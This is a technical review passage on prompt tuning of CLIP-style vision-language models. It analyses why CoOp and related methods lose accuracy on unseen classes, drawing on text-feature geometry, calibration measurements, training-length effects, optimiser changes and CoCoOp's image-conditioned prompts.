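The trade-off appears even in an invented example with two feature channels (coordinates). Suppose tuning multiplies the first channel of every text feature by $s_1$ and the second by $s_2$, and moves $(s_1, s_2)$ from (1, 1) to (1.8, 0.2). The base classes are A = (1, −0.5) and B = −A. The new classes are C = (0.1, 1) and D = −C. A class's score is the plain dot product of its text feature and the image feature, and the gap is the correct class's score minus its rival's.

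| | Image feature | Correct class's text feature, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: image of A, rival B | (0.3, 0.8) | (1, −0.5) → (1.8, −0.1) | −0.2 → +0.92 |
| New: image of C, rival D | (−0.6, 0.3) | (0.1, 1) → (0.18, 0.2) | +0.48 → −0.096 |

Before tuning, A scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.1 on its own image and B scores +0.1, so the model misclassifies the image because of the second channel. Turning that channel down and the first one up raises A's score to 0.54 − 0.08 = 0.46 and corrects the error. The same change lowers C's score on its own image from 0.24 to −0.048, because that score depended on the second channel. The tuned model now assigns this image to D, although untuned CLIP classified it correctly.

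For any scaling $(s_1, s_2)$, the base gap is $0.6s_1 - 0.8s_2$ and the new gap is $-0.12s_1 + 0.6s_2$. Both gaps are positive, and the model classifies both images correctly, whenever $s_1/s_2$ is between 4/3 and 5. At (1.4, 0.6), for instance, the gaps are 0.36 and 0.19. The training in the example goes further because cross-entropy keeps falling as the base gap widens, even after the answer is right. The first part of the change fixes the base-class error without causing a new-class error, and the rest mostly increases confidence on the base image.

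The same tuning would have helped a different pair of new classes, distinguished mainly by the first channel. The example shows that a shared change can help one half of the classes and hurt the other, but not how often this happens in a real text encoder, where the features have hundreds of channels and the context affects them nonlinearly. Four sets of measurements on tuned prompts address that question.

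### Distance from the hand-written text features

Yao, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Visual-Language Prompt Tuning with Knowledge-guided Context Optimization*, measured the Euclidean distance between the text features that learned and hand-written prompts produce for the same class. Across the 11 datasets, larger distances went with larger losses in CoOp's new-class accuracy relative to CLIP. DTD had both the greatest distance and the greatest loss, 20.63% of CLIP's accuracy. Yao et al. describe the loss as forgetting general knowledge that the hand-written prompt carried. Their method, KgCoOp, penalises the distance during training.

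Eleven datasets is a small sample, and their ranking by loss is not stable. In the 2022 results from the CoCoOp paper, CoOp's largest relative loss was on FGVCAircraft, at 38.6%, followed by DTD at 31.3%. When Yao and colleagues retrained CoOp, the average loss was much smaller, with 67.99% accuracy on new classes instead of 63.22%.

A more basic difficulty is that datasets differ in how much tuning they need, and a prompt will probably move the text features further on datasets that need more. Kamiya and colleagues measured this movement by writing each text feature as a weighted sum of the features of 10,000 common caption words, before and after CoOp tuning. They used CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder and 16 images per class. On average, only 1.6 of a class's ten highest-weighted words stayed in its top ten after tuning. For EuroSAT's "Annual Crop Land", "farmland" and "crops" fell below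 rank 100, while "defend" and "baseman" rose into the top ten. For the Fiat 500 Convertible in StanfordCars, "fiat" and "convertible" stayed near the top.

Some of this turnover may come from the decomposition itself, because near-synonyms can replace one another in the sum, and the top ten words are only a sample of the roughly 450 that a typical learned feature needs. But across the 11 datasets, the size of the change had a correlation of 0.64 with the gain in accuracy on the trained classes. Kamiya and colleagues call this result exploratory, since EuroSAT, with a gain of 60.3 points, could account for much of the correlation.

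So bigger changes in the text features seem to go with both bigger gains on the base classes and bigger losses on the new ones. The 2022 accuracies fit this pattern, with a correlation of about 0.57 between CoOp's base-class gain and its new-class loss across the 11 datasets. Almost any measure of how much the prompt has changed would then correlate somewhat with the new-class loss, whether or not it captures the cause.

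Changing the distance deliberately gives better evidence. When Yao and colleagues raised the strength of their penalty from 0 to 1 and then 8, the mean squared distance on ImageNet fell from 0.18 to 0.038 and then 0.006. For features of length one, these distances correspond to angles of roughly 24, 11 and 4 degrees. The harmonic mean H (evidently averaged over all 11 datasets) rose from 75.38 to 76.18 and then 77.0. At a strength of 10, the distance fell to 0.005, but H dropped to 76.79.

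The experiment shows that movement of the text features causes the loss, but with the encoders frozen, nothing else could cause it. At zero distance the tuned model is CLIP with a hand-written prompt, so its new-class accuracy must equal CLIP's. The experiment doesn't show whether the loss depends on how far the features move or only on movement in some directions.

### Similarities between classes

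Direction is the subject of Jung and Lee (2025), in *Learning Generalizable Prompt for CLIP with Class Similarity Knowledge*. They looked at how similar the text features of different classes are to one another. For N classes, they computed

$$P_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\cos(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\cos(z_i,z_k)/\tau)} \quad (i \neq j), \qquad P_{ii}=0$$

Row i of P shows how class i's similarity is spread over the other classes. The softmax uses CLIP's temperature, so P magnifies small differences in cosine similarity.

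They trained CoOp on the base half of EuroSAT and compared P for the learned and hand-written prompts over all ten classes. With the hand-written prompt, the similarities in P made sense. With the learned prompt, "River" was closer to "Forest" than to "Sea or Lake", and "Sea or Lake" was abnormally close to "Highway or Road". They also plotted the class scores of new-class test images in two dimensions. Images of rivers and of seas or lakes formed separate clusters under the hand-written prompt but overlapped heavily under the learned one.

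The strange similarities are between base classes ("Forest" and "Highway or Road") and new ones ("River" and "Sea or Lake"). The standard test keeps the two groups apart, so these similarities would directly lower accuracy only when the model chooses among all ten classes. The standard score suffers because the model confuses rivers with lakes, which is visible in the plot of image scores but not in the similarity matrix.

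The similarity matrix P cannot show in general whether the model classifies correctly, because it compares text features with each other, while classification compares them with image features. If tuning rotated all the text features together, every entry of P would stay the same, but the text features would no longer line up with the image features. Two classes can also become less similar in P without the model getting better at telling their images apart. Sensible similarities are therefore only a sign that the text encoder still represents the class names properly.

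The distorted matrix comes from one small dataset, EuroSAT. On that dataset, the penalty Jung and Lee designed to preserve the similarities raised CoOp's new-class accuracy from 55.25% to 69.01%. When added to two methods that already restrain or enrich the prompt, the penalty slightly lowered new-class accuracy, from 67.95% to 66.61% for KgCoOp and from 75.03% to 74.38% for TCP. These two small drops may be due to chance, because EuroSAT results vary widely between runs.

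### How well each channel separates the classes

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DePT*, looked inside the features, channel by channel. Their "channel importance" for channel r, over N test images and M classes, is

$$\mathrm{CI}^{(r)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}\big(z_{y_j}^{(r)} f_j^{(r)}\big)}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(z_i^{(r)} f_j^{(r)}\big)}$$

where $y_j$ is the correct class of image j and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The product of a text value and an image value is what that channel contributes to the cosine similarity. The numerator is the contribution to the correct class, and the denominator is the average over all classes. A value above 1 means that the channel favours the correct class more than it favours the average one.

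Zhang and colleagues compared each channel's importance for the base and new classes of FGVCAircraft and EuroSAT under two models. One was ordinary CoOp, and the other, which they call an oracle, was a prompt trained on labelled images of both base and new classes, which the benchmark does not allow. Under CoOp, most channels were more important for the base classes than for the new ones. Under the oracle, the ratio of base to new importance was close to 1 for most channels, and new-class accuracy was much higher. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most channels under CoOp come to hold knowledge specific to the base classes, and that knowledge useful to both groups is largely lost. They built a two-part classifier to keep base-specific and shared knowledge separate.

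The collapse is an inference, because the comparison doesn't include zero-shot CLIP. Training on the base classes is meant to make the channels better at separating those classes, so the ratio could rise above 1 even if the new-class values were unchanged from CLIP's. The two halves also differ in difficulty before any tuning, so the ratio for untuned CLIP is needed as a baseline. The oracle was trained on labelled images of the new classes, so its better values on them are expected. CoOp did lose new-class accuracy on both datasets in these runs (17.30% on FGVCAircraft, against 36.29% for zero-shot CLIP in the 2022 results), but the channel measurements don't show what caused the loss.

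In the channel importance formula, the size of the image value, $|f_j^{(r)}|$, appears in both numerator and denominator and cancels, leaving only its sign. Multiplying one channel of every text feature by the same number also cancels, apart from small effects of rescaling each feature to length one. The measure therefore doesn't reflect how much a channel weighs in the final score. In the two-channel example, where tuning gives the first channel nine times the weight of the second, channel importance would be the same before and after. The change that the formula measured in CoOp must be a change in how classes are arranged within a channel.

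### Confidence

The remaining account is about calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort test images into bins by the probability of the predicted class, take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average these differences, weighted by the number of images in each bin. ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so researchers plot accuracy against confidence to find out.

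*Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) and, a few months later, *M-PFT* (Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues, 2026) report that prompt-tuned models are typically underconfident on base classes and overconfident on new ones. However, in *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and Wei (2024) found underconfidence on base classes with KgCoOp but not with CoOp, which stayed well calibrated. All figures in the table are percentages, which Ahamed and colleagues averaged over 10 datasets and Wang and colleagues over 11.

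| Study and model | Base accuracy | Base ECE | New accuracy | New ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: CLIP | 69.49 | 3.58 | 74.32 | 4.61 |
| Wang and colleagues: CoOp | 82.97 | 3.07 | 61.74 | 14.58 |
| Wang and colleagues: KgCoOp | 82.29 | 5.82 | 72.21 | 4.48 |
| Ahamed and colleagues: CLIP | 69.21 | 3.79 | 74.92 | 4.65 |
| Ahamed and colleagues: CoOp | 81.54 | 6.82 | 69.25 | 12.63 |
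| Ahamed and colleagues: KgCoOp | 81.72 | 6.37 | 74.07 | 3.90 |

Both studies find that CoOp is badly overconfident on new classes and KgCoOp is not. Their results for CoOp's calibration on base classes differ, as do their geometric explanations of the overconfidence.

Wang and colleagues argue that cross-entropy spreads the text features apart, including those of new classes. It pushes each wrong class's text feature away from the image feature, and because the image features are fixed, the text features move away from one another. Wider spacing means larger score gaps and higher confidence. On UCF101, they found that the average distance from each text feature to its nearest neighbours was clearly larger under CoOp than under CLIP, for both base and new classes. Strengthening KgCoOp's penalty brought the distance back towards CLIP's.

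Ahamed and colleagues argue nearly the reverse for base classes, that tuning makes their text features cluster together. If $\theta$ is the angle between the features of the top two classes, the ratio of their probabilities satisfies

$$\left|\log\frac{p_j}{p_k}\right| \le \frac{2\sin(\theta/2)}{\tau}$$

so a small angle limits confidence. The inequality is correct, but it is too loose to explain much. With 1/τ at its cap of 100, it would hold the winner to nine times the runner-up's probability only if the two features were about 1.3 degrees apart. Their other evidence is a correlation across datasets between the angles and the calibration error, which they acknowledge is weak for base classes, and an experiment in which pushing the text features apart lowered the base-class error of MaPLe from 3.29 to 2.49. That shows that spacing affects calibration, not that tuning had reduced the spacing.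 The direct measurement by Wang and colleagues is stronger evidence, at least for CoOp on UCF101.

Different settings may explain part of the disagreement, because Ahamed and colleagues trained CoOp with 16 context vectors instead of the four used in the standard base-to-new test. It isn't yet clear whether CoOp makes a model underconfident on base classes.

CoOp is overconfident on new classes, partly because its accuracy on them is lower than CLIP's. A model's average confidence can't differ from its accuracy by more than its expected calibration error (ECE), so in the results of Wang and colleagues, CoOp's average confidence on new classes was at most 76.3%, and CLIP's was between 69.7% and 78.9%. Average confidence may not have risen, since the 12.6-point fall in accuracy could account for the growth in ECE on its own. Wang and colleagues do show wider score gaps under CoOp on DTD, so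 confidence probably did rise on some datasets.

The same calculation applies to KgCoOp on the base classes. Its average confidence was at least 76.5%, compared with at most 73.1% for CLIP. This increase was smaller than the 12.8-point gain in accuracy, which leaves KgCoOp underconfident.

Miscalibration also can't cause the wrong predictions, because multiplying all of a model's scores by a positive constant changes the probabilities but not the predictions. In Ahamed and colleagues' experiments with MaPLe, anchoring the text features to CLIP's cut the new-class calibration error from 6.18 to 4.28, but accuracy on those classes fell slightly, from 75.64% to 75.36%. Pushing the text features apart without anchoring them improved calibration on the base classes but lowered new-class accuracy to 72.06%.

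### One change or several causes

The two-channel example helps clarify this because it contains a single change and the measures can be applied to it. Tuning rotates C's text feature by 36 degrees and A's by 23, so both end up far from where they started. The cosine similarity between C and A rises from −0.36 to +0.63. C was closer to B before tuning and is now closer to A, which is the same kind of distortion as the river that resembles a forest. With all features scaled to length one, as in CLIP, the image of C was more similar to C's text feature than to D's by 0.71 before tuning. Afterwards it is more similar to D's by 0.53, so the model makes the error with high confidence. The same two multiplications move the features, distort their similarity and cause overconfidence on a new class, and leave only channel importance unchanged.

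The results of adding penalties to real prompts suggest a similar overlap. Jung and Lee found that preserving similarities added 7.14 points to CoOp's average new-class accuracy but only 0.83 points to that of KgCoOp, which already limits distance. If distance and distorted similarity did separate damage, preserving similarities should have helped KgCoOp much more. This evidence isn't decisive, because KgCoOp's accuracy of 73.15% was already near CLIP's and left less to recover. But an overlap is also expected geometrically, because text features that stay where the hand-written prompts put them also keep the same similarities to one another.

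Yao and colleagues restricted how far the text features of the base classes could move, which raised CoOp's new-class accuracy from 67.99% to 73.6% but lowered base accuracy by 1.9 points. Wang and colleagues left the base classes free and penalised only the movement of other nouns, drawn from WordNet, an English word database. CoOp's new-class accuracy rose from 61.74% to 72.01%, and base accuracy went from 82.97% to 83.20%. So the text features of the base classes can move a long way without much harm to the new classes, as long as the context leaves the features of other words close to where CLIP had them. This counts against distance itself as a cause and fits the gradient argument, in which the damage occurs because the loss does not constrain how the features of other classes change.

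The nouns need not be close to the new classes. Wang and colleagues reduced the calibration error on new classes from 14.58 to 7.09 using words related to the base classes, to 7.33 using random nouns, and to 7.72 using deliberately unrelated ones. Jung and Lee also found that random WordNet nouns raised new-class accuracy significantly, though less than class names that a language model had suggested for each dataset. CoOp's context therefore seems to disturb how the text encoder handles nouns in general, including the names of new classes.

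## When during training new-class accuracy falls

The gradient argument explains how training on base classes can lower accuracy on new classes, but not when the drop occurs. If base-class accuracy rises mostly early in training and new-class accuracy falls mostly late, shorter training would avoid much of the trade-off.

### CoOp's change of direction

In *Understanding and Mitigating Overfitting in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) tracked CoOp's test accuracy on Caltech101 during training. Accuracy on the base classes rose for about 10 epochs (passes over the training images) and then declined until training ended at epoch 50. Accuracy on the new classes kept falling and finished far below zero-shot CLIP's. The training metrics don't reveal either decline, because accuracy on the training images keeps rising and the loss keeps shrinking.

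To see whether CoOp learns something different late in training, Ma and colleagues saved the context vectors after every epoch. They ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, separately on the vectors from epochs 1 to 10 and those from epochs 31 to 50. In each period, a single direction accounted for about 90% of the variation. The early and late directions were nearly perpendicular. Their inner product, which would be 0 if they were exactly perpendicular and 1 or −1 if they lay along the same line, was −0.010 on Caltech101, −0.012 on OxfordPets, −0.055 on StanfordCars and −0.056 on DTD.

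Ma and colleagues conclude that CoOp learns generalisable features early and spurious ones late, but the inner products by themselves show only that training changed direction. The prompts had 16 context vectors of 512 numbers each, and in a space of 8,192 dimensions, the inner product of two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.01. Two unrelated stretches of training would therefore look nearly perpendicular even if the second did not reduce new-class accuracy.

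Their retraining experiment is better evidence. They trained CoOp twice more from the same starting vectors, each time keeping only the part of the gradient that lay in the chosen directions. If the rows of $U$ are those directions and α is the learning rate, the update is

$$v \leftarrow v - \alpha\, U^\top U\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v}$$

On Caltech101 with one image per class, base test accuracy rose and stayed high when the prompt could move only in the early directions. When the prompt could move only in the late directions, accuracy rose and then fell, much as in ordinary CoOp, so the late directions are not purely harmful. The experiment measured only base accuracy, so it doesn't show that the late directions cause the loss on new classes.

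Subspace Prompt Tuning (SubPT) turns this experiment into a training method:

1. Train CoOp as usual and save the context vectors after every epoch.
2. Apply principal component analysis to the vectors from the early epochs and keep the main directions, usually ten.
3. Return to the original starting vectors and train again for the full schedule, projecting every gradient onto those directions.

With four shots, the early period is the first 30 of 100 epochs. The second run can then move the prompt in only ten dimensions instead of 8,192. The averages below use the ResNet-50 image encoder and four shots.

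| Method | Base | New |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 65.17 | 69.05 |
| CoOp | 72.10 | 58.75 |
| CoOp with SubPT | 72.57 | 62.30 |

SubPT recovered 3.55 of the 10.30 points that CoOp had lost on new classes, about a third, and base accuracy rose slightly. New-class accuracy improved on every dataset except Flowers102, but it exceeded CLIP's only on ImageNet, by 0.27 points. (The paper also adds a form of anchoring, the Novel Feature Learner, which recovers more.) If late training caused most of the loss, removing the late directions should have recovered more than that third. The small recovery fits the Caltech101 curve, in which new-class accuracy falls from the start.

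The drops in base and new-class accuracy also seem to be separate problems. CoOp's new-class accuracy was 10.4 points below CLIP's on Flowers102 and 30.5 points below on EuroSAT, though Ma and colleagues saw no overfitting on either dataset.

### A rise before the fall

*Rethinking Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models in Two Stages* (Farina, Mancini and colleagues, 2025) reports a different pattern for three methods that keep the prompt "a photo of a" and adjust small parts of both encoders instead. LoRA adds a trainable correction to weight matrices in the attention layers, and builds it from two thin matrices to keep the number of parameters small. BitFit trains only the bias terms, the constants each layer adds to its output. LayerNorm tuning trains only the scale and shift of the normalisation layers.

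They tuned CLIP with the ViT-B/16 encoder on 16 images per base class of DTD and FGVCAircraft, and measured accuracy on held-out images during training. Accuracy first rose on both base and new classes, then began to fall on new classes while still rising on base classes. The decline began early in the full 8,000-update schedule. On FGVCAircraft, the plots that show both phases end after 225 updates for LoRA, 125 for BitFit and 1,250 for LayerNorm tuning.

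Farina and colleagues argue that in the second phase the model specialises in the base classes and loses knowledge that would have helped with the rest of the dataset. They distinguish this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training images but increasingly badly on other images of the same classes. Here, accuracy on unseen images of the base classes was still improving.

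The supplement to *Rethinking Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models in Two Stages* shows the same two phases on UCF101 and EuroSAT. They also appear on ImageNet and SUN397 with LoRA and BitFit, but with LayerNorm tuning, new-class accuracy on those two datasets levelled off instead of falling. Farina and colleagues suspect the reason is that LayerNorm tuning has only 61,000 parameters, compared with 125,000 for BitFit and 184,000 for LoRA, while both datasets have many classes and therefore many training images. On Food101 and OxfordPets, base accuracy fell or stopped improving at about the same time as new-class accuracy fell, which does look like ordinary overfitting. This may also explain why CoOp was worse than CLIP on Food101 in 2022, even on the base classes.

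The trade-off also occurs when CLIP is adapted with LoRA instead of learned prompts. CLIP-LoRA, which applies LoRA for the full schedule, averages 85.32% on the base classes, 15.98 points above zero-shot CLIP, and 70.63% on the new classes, 3.59 points below it. Its new-class accuracy is lower than CLIP's on nine of the 11 datasets, with the largest drop, from 36.29% to 26.03%, on FGVCAircraft. When Farina and colleagues stopped LoRA after about 1,440 updates, as the first stage of their own method, 2SFS, new-class accuracy averaged 73.65%, almost as high as CLIP's 74.22%.

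### Does CoOp improve new classes first?

Ma and colleagues saw new-class accuracy fall throughout training, whereas Farina and colleagues saw it rise first. Their experiments differ in nearly every setting:

| | Ma and colleagues | Farina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters | Context vectors (8,192 numbers) | Parts of both encoders (61,000 to 184,000 numbers) |
| Image encoder | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
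| Shots | 1 or 4 | 16 |
| Starting point | Random context vectors | "a photo of a" |
| New-class curves shown for | Caltech101 | Eight other datasets |

The random starting point probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Random vectors lack the helpful wording of a hand-written prompt, so they should leave more room for early improvement. The image encoder and number of shots don't seem to explain it either. When Zhang and colleagues trained CoOp with 16 shots, its average new-class accuracy across the 11 datasets generally fell from epoch 1 to epoch 10 as base accuracy rose.

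A more likely reason is that the methods train different parts of the model. LoRA, BitFit and LayerNorm tuning change the image features as well as the text features. Better image features for textures or satellite photographs could help with every class in the dataset, including those absent from training. CoOp changes only the text features, so any improvement shared across classes has to come from them.

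The curves could still miss a short rise in new-class accuracy, because Zhang and colleagues first measured it after a full epoch, which on ImageNet means 8,000 training images. The supplement by Farina and colleagues has no learning curves for CoOp, but it includes CoOp prompts trained for only 30% of the usual schedule. These prompts averaged 68.27% on new classes, 5.05 points above the 2022 figure for CoOp and 5.95 points below CLIP. The shorter training gave higher new-class accuracy than the 2022 results on ten datasets, but not on EuroSAT.

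ImageNet is the only dataset on which these shortened runs beat CLIP, and the one where training was cut most. Farina and colleagues had already reduced its full schedule to 10 epochs, so the shortened run trained the prompt for only about three. CLIP with "a photo of a", CoOp's usual starting point, has a new-class accuracy of 68.14% on ImageNet. CoOp reached 71.11% after the three epochs, but 67.88% in the 2022 results, which probably come from a much longer schedule. The experiments were separate, but they suggest that CoOp can also improve accuracy on new classes before reducing it. ImageNet may be a favourable case, because its 500 base classes constrain the shared context much more than EuroSAT's five.

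On the other datasets, new-class accuracy may have peaked well before 30% of the schedule, or it may not have peaked at all. Measuring CoOp's new-class accuracy every few updates in the standard setting would show which happened.

### Why re-run CoOp baselines do better

Differences in training length probably also explain much of a discrepancy between published CoOp results. The figures below are all for 16 shots and the ViT-B/16 encoder.

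| Source of the CoOp result | Base | New |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues (2022) | 82.69 | 63.22 |
| Wang and colleagues | 82.97 | 61.74 |
| Yao and colleagues | 82.63 | 67.99 |
| Ahamed and colleagues (10 datasets) | 81.54 | 69.25 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 81.50 | 69.77 |

Base accuracy varies by only 1.5 points, but new-class accuracy varies by 8. This is consistent with base accuracy leveling off early and further training mainly changing new-class accuracy.

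The CoOp paper's schedule runs for up to 200 epochs with 16 shots. Zhang and colleagues studied training length over only the first 10 epochs and report that performance had levelled off by then, so their CoOp baseline was probably trained for about that long. Its accuracy is 1.19 points lower than the 2022 CoOp figures on base classes and 6.55 points higher on new ones, which removes about 60% of the original new-class loss relative to CLIP. On SUN397 and Food101, it is more accurate than the 2022 version on both base and new classes. Its new-class accuracy on SUN397 is 76.07%, compared with 65.89% in 2022 and 75.35% for CLIP.

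The runs differ in prompt length as well as training length. Zhang and colleagues list about 8,000 trainable parameters for CoOp, which corresponds to 16 context vectors instead of the usual four. When Ma and colleagues compared the two lengths, CoOp's new-class accuracy was higher with 16 vectors, by 1.2 points on Caltech101 and 2.4 on Food101, so the longer prompt may account for part of the gain. FGVCAircraft is an exception, because the re-run scored lower than the 2022 result on both base classes (31.70% against 40.44%) and new classes (17.30% against 22.30%).

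Results with four shots vary too. *CoCoA-Mix* (2025) reports that CoOp reaches 77.23% on base classes and 68.56% on new ones. Ma and colleagues found a loss of 10.30 points on new classes, more than twice the 4.65 points in *Prompt-aligned Gradient for Prompt Tuning* (2022), which introduced ProGrad, although both used ResNet-50 and four shots. More than half of that difference arises because zero-shot CLIP's new-class accuracy is 3.14 points lower in the ProGrad paper.

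The choice of baseline can greatly change how good a newer method looks. In the 2022 results, CoCoOp beats CoOp by 8.47 points on new classes. When Zhang and colleagues reran both methods, the lead was 2.41 points (72.18% against 69.77%). A new method compared with CoOp's published 63.22% may therefore show an improvement that CoOp could have achieved through shorter training.

### Stopping early without seeing the new classes

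Early stopping means ending training when accuracy on a validation set begins to fall. Validation images of the base classes are little use here, because base accuracy usually keeps rising after new-class accuracy has started to drop. Labelled images of the new classes would show when to stop, but the benchmark doesn't allow them.

Ma and colleagues consider even a base-class validation set unrealistic when each class has only a few labelled images. But they set SubPT's early period to the whole training schedule on Flowers102 and EuroSAT because they had observed no overfitting on those datasets, and checking for overfitting requires held-out images.

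Another option is to choose a stopping point on one dataset and use it on the others. Farina and colleagues did this with LoRA, using ImageNet's validation set to choose to stop at 30% of their training budget, or about 1,440 updates. But the best stopping point varies a lot between datasets. Their LoRA plots show the turning point within the first 90 updates on EuroSAT, whereas the ImageNet plot runs to 2,000 updates. After 1,440 updates, new-class accuracy was above CLIP's on ImageNet (71.60% against 68.14%) and SUN397 (79.05% against 75.35%), but well below it on Flowers102 (70.95% against 77.80%) and FGVCAircraft (31.37% against 36.29%).

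The number of images in each update also matters. Farina and colleagues suspected that the LayerNorm stage of 2SFS was running too long on EuroSAT. They cut the batch size from 32 images to one, so the same number of updates covered far fewer images, and the harmonic mean rose from 79.29 to 84.32. They leave for future work a stopping rule that needs no validation data.

A developer could also withhold a few base classes from training and stop when accuracy on them falls. This would match the problem of unseen classes more closely than withholding images does, but it leaves fewer classes to train on, and EuroSAT has only five base classes.

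Published training schedules may already reflect some information about the new classes. Zhang and colleagues compared training lengths using test accuracy on all 11 datasets, including the new classes. A single number of epochs shared by 11 datasets can't be closely fitted to any of them, but someone with only base-class images couldn't have chosen it in the same way.

### Changing the optimiser

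Rajoli, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *SAMPLe*, leave the prompt's design alone and change how training searches for it. Their method builds on sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for parameters whose loss stays low when they are moved slightly. For parameters θ, SAM minimises the highest loss within a distance ρ:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} L(\theta+\epsilon)$$

Each update computes the gradient and takes a step of length ρ in the direction that increases the loss. It then computes a second gradient at that point and applies it to the original parameters.

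SAMPLe minimises the sum of two losses:

$$L(\theta) + L(\theta + \epsilon^* - \alpha\, g_B)$$

Here $\epsilon^*$ is SAM's uphill step, α is a small constant, and $g_B$ is the component of the current batch's gradient perpendicular to the gradient over the whole training set. The first loss keeps the prompt accurate on the training images. The second favours a flat region and, to a first approximation, also encourages agreement between $g_B$ and the gradient at the shifted point. Computing the full gradient at every update would take a lot of computation, so SAMPLe uses a running average of batch gradients instead. In Rajoli and colleagues' setting, the current batch supplies 85% of that average, so it only roughly approximates the full gradient.

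| CoOp trained with | Base | New |
|---|---|---|
| Original optimiser (2022 figures) | 82.69 | 63.22 |
| SAM | 80.10 | 73.28 |
| SAMPLe | 81.52 | 76.76 |

CoOp trained with SAMPLe beats zero-shot CLIP by 12.18 points on base classes and 2.54 on new ones. Its new-class accuracy is 13.54 points higher than that of CoOp alone. Plain SAM provides 10.06 of those points, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on SAMPLe's additional term.

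The first row of the table repeats the 2022 figures exactly. Rajoli and colleagues state that they kept each method's original training settings, but the table doesn't include a result from running CoOp with the ordinary optimiser in their own code. Since other groups reached almost 70% on new classes with ordinary CoOp, the effect of the optimiser may be much smaller than 13.54 points.

SAMPLe probably improves new-class accuracy more than stopping an ordinary run earlier would. CoOp as retrained by Zhang and colleagues has almost the same base accuracy as CoOp with SAMPLe (81.50% and 81.52%), but its new-class accuracy is 6.99 points lower. The two groups' other settings may differ, so a fair test would train CoOp with both optimisers in the same code and compare new-class accuracy at equal base accuracy.

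It is also unclear why a flat minimum should help with new classes. The usual argument is that small differences between training and test images do little harm at a flat minimum, but this concerns new images of the same classes, and SAMPLe's loss contains only base classes. Flatness may help by favouring contexts where small changes have less effect on the text encoder's output. If this also holds for other class names, further changes to the context would disturb the new classes less.

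## Making the prompt depend on the image or the class

CoOp learns one set of context vectors and uses it for every image and class. Zhou and colleagues blamed this fixed context for CoOp's lower accuracy on new classes. In their successor to CoOp, CoCoOp (Conditional Context Optimization), the context changes with each image. Later methods make the context depend on the class instead.

### How CoCoOp works

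CoCoOp keeps CoOp's four context vectors and adds a small network called the Meta-Net. It classifies an image x as follows:

1. The frozen image encoder computes the image feature f.
2. The Meta-Net, h, turns f into a vector as long as one context vector.
3. CoCoOp adds this vector to each of the context vectors.
4. The text encoder combines the adjusted context with each class name, which gives this image its own set of text features.
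5. The usual softmax compares f with those text features.

In symbols, the context vectors and the prompt for class i become

$$v_m(x) = v_m + h_\theta(f), \qquad t_i(x) = [v_1(x), \dots, v_M(x), c_i]$$

Training adjusts the context vectors and the Meta-Net's parameters θ together, using CoOp's cross-entropy loss over the base classes. The Meta-Net has two linear layers with a ReLU between them. The first reduces the image feature from 512 numbers to 32, and the second expands it back to 512. All M context vectors share one Meta-Net, whereas a separate network for each would need M times as many parameters.

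Zhou and colleagues expected this to transfer better because it shifts the focus from a particular set of classes to each image, and so to the task as a whole. They compare it to image captioning, where the text has to describe each image. The analogy is loose because CoCoOp doesn't train on captions. Its only training signal is still the correct base class, so the loss leaves the text features of new classes as unconstrained as before. A photo of a new class also gives the Meta-Net an input unlike those it was trained on, and nothing in training ensures that the resulting shift in the prompt will suit that photo.

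### Results and cost

CoCoOp averaged 80.47% on the base classes and 71.69% on the new ones, for a harmonic mean of 75.83. It recovered 8.47 of the 11.00 points that CoOp had lost on new classes, but its base accuracy was 2.22 points lower than CoOp's.

| Dataset | Base | Compared with CoOp | New | Compared with CoOp | Compared with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGVCAircraft | 33.41 | −7.03 | 23.71 | +1.41 | −12.58 |
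| Flowers102 | 94.87 | −2.73 | 71.75 | +12.08 | −6.05 |
| UCF101 | 82.33 | −2.36 | 73.45 | +17.40 | −4.05 |
| EuroSAT | 87.49 | −4.70 | 60.04 | +5.30 | −4.01 |
| DTD | 77.01 | −2.43 | 56.00 | +14.82 | −3.90 |
| StanfordCars | 70.49 | −7.63 | 73.59 | +13.19 | −1.30 |
| Caltech101 | 97.96 | −0.04 | 93.81 | +4.00 | −0.19 |
| Food101 | 90.70 | +2.37 | 91.29 | +9.03 | +0.07 |
| OxfordPets | 95.20 | +1.53 | 97.69 | +2.40 | +0.43 |
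| SUN397 | 79.74 | −0.86 | 76.86 | +10.97 | +1.51 |
| ImageNet | 75.98 | −0.49 | 70.43 | +2.55 | +2.29 |
| Average | 80.47 | −2.22 | 71.69 | +8.47 | −2.53 |

CoCoOp beat CoOp on the new classes of every dataset but remained below zero-shot CLIP on seven of the 11. It clearly failed on FGVCAircraft, where it lost about half of CoOp's gain over zero-shot CLIP on the base classes and recovered only a tenth of CoOp's loss on the new ones. Its harmonic mean there was 27.74, lower than both CoOp's (28.75) and CLIP's (31.09). Zhou and colleagues note that this dataset benefits from a longer context.

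The number of training images seems to matter more. *Plug-and-play Class-aware Knowledge Injection for Prompt Learning with Visual-Language Model* (Yin, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that CoCoOp's accuracy on the new aircraft classes is 35.8% with one image per base class, 36.7% with four and 23.8% with 16. CLIP scores about 36% on the new classes, so CoCoOp roughly matches it with one or four images per class and falls well below it only with 16.

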